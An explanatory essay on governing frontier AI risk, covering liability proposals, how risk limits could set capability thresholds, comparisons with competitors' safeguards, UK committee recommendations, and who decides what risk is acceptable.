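Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

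The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Those organizations often have less power and money, and are worse placed to spot the risks. The committee thinks responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a biased credit score, that could be the developer that chose the training data or the bank that applied the score to the wrong people, so a rule that always held the same party responsible would sometimes pick the wrong one.

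Liability law applies without an official definition of a catastrophe, so a person who loses $400 can in principle sue. In practice few people sue over that amount, so the two million victims of the hypothetical fraud would need a class action or a public prosecutor.

### Deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues want limits on risk to guide capability thresholds. In their method, a regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then maps how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

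Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that experts think criminals make five serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of an attack is then about 5 in 10,000 a year. A model that multiplies each attempt's chance of success by k adds 5(k − 1) in 10,000. To stay within the limit, k can be at most 1.2, so the capability threshold is a 20% relative increase in an attempt's chance of success.

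If filters keep the model from helping in nine out of ten attempts, the model adds only a tenth as much risk, and k can rise to 3. A company could use this calculation to decide how good its filters must be before it releases a stronger model.

The main objection is that nobody knows the numbers used to set the threshold. It would drop from a 20% improvement to 2% if the true chance of an attack without AI were ten times higher than the experts think, and rise to 200% if the chance were ten times lower. Tests of the model are also too imprecise. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35, so it could not show whether the models were above or below 1.2, the 20% threshold, even if success in the laboratory translated directly into successful attacks.

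Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that, until the methods improve, estimates should inform decisions alongside expert judgment and safe design, but not determine them. Regulators can also make estimates harder to manipulate, for example by having different outside experts estimate each step of an attack, so that no one person can control the total. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't stated that level.

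The reply is convincing within limits. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is too rough to choose between 1.2 and 1.3 for k, but it can show when a company's biology threshold allows thousands of times more expected deaths than its cyber threshold. Requiring people to state their assumptions is also useful, because someone who has studied criminals or hospitals can then correct those assumptions.

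Someone still has to choose the limit, and limits in other industries vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

### Risk relative to competitors' models

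Another dispute is about what to compare a model with. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's chatbot, a company may argue that its own filters accomplish little. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

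The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival's model has weaker ones is strongest for deliberate misuse. A determined attacker will look for the least protected model, so strict filters on the others mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists. But Williams and colleagues show that the total risk stays the same only if several conditions hold. Attackers must know about the dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The company must also judge the rival's abilities and safeguards correctly, although it often has trouble measuring its own.

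The argument fails for accidents, because those increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a popular chatbot has 500 million users and good safeguards, and its advice seriously injures one user in 10 million each year. A careless rival has 10 million users and injures one in a million. Together they injure 60 people a year. If the popular company lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, the total rises to 510, even though its chatbot is then no more dangerous to each user than the rival's already was.

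Comparison with rivals also allows the least careful company to set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people. Anthropic now requires its board's approval when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparison with rivals, but outsiders don't control this check. The EU's Code of Practice appears to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may do the same for other safeguards.

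A court could take a harsher view. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some legal systems would hold all five operators liable.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make this decision. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The UK has no law specifically for frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute can't require a company to share a model before release, or to act when the two disagree about safety.

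The committee's first gap is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release, no duty to report incidents, no power to halt deployment, and inadequate ways for victims to get redress. The committee thinks five measures may be necessary together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
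- a digital rights framework with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

This combination covers more of the steps from capability to remedy than SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models do. It would regulate a company's internal tests, which caused the harm in July, and give injured people a remedy. So far it is only a set of recommendations, not a statute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the committee's chair on November 30 that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI that day, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

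The rules and proposals differ widely in how much say they give the people at risk.

| Rule or proposal | Who sets the acceptable risk | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with the AI Office checking | Answer surveys or join consultations, if the developer holds any |
| SB 53 | The state defines catastrophe; the developer decides what to release | Report a critical incident to the state |
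| SAFE AI Act draft | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models | Sue after an AI system harms them |
| UK committee | The government, answering to Parliament | Vote, and use any new rights to a remedy |
| Koessler and colleagues | Preferably regulators | Take part in public consultation on the limit |

Under the EU Code, community consultation is one of several optional ways to gather evidence, so a developer can follow the Code without speaking to anyone it might harm. The Act gives companies that build on a model a specific right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, but doesn't give outsiders that right. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, which helps only those who realize that a frontier model was involved. None of the five gives affected people a vote on a particular release.

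*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that treating risk as a technical property of models hides human choices about what to name and measure, and sidelines rights and remedies. The figure of 50 deaths is one such choice. No experiment could show that it should be 50 rather than 5 or 500, so AI developers have no special authority to set it.

Ordinary people could help pick the risk limit without knowing how a model works. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators consulted the public when setting their safety goals in the early 1980s. A panel of citizens could hear what risks other industries accept, question engineers and victims, and choose between a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Engineers would then work out which capabilities and safeguards kept a model within that limit. But a British panel could speak only for people in Britain, and companies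 in the US and China develop most of the leading models. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a global convention.
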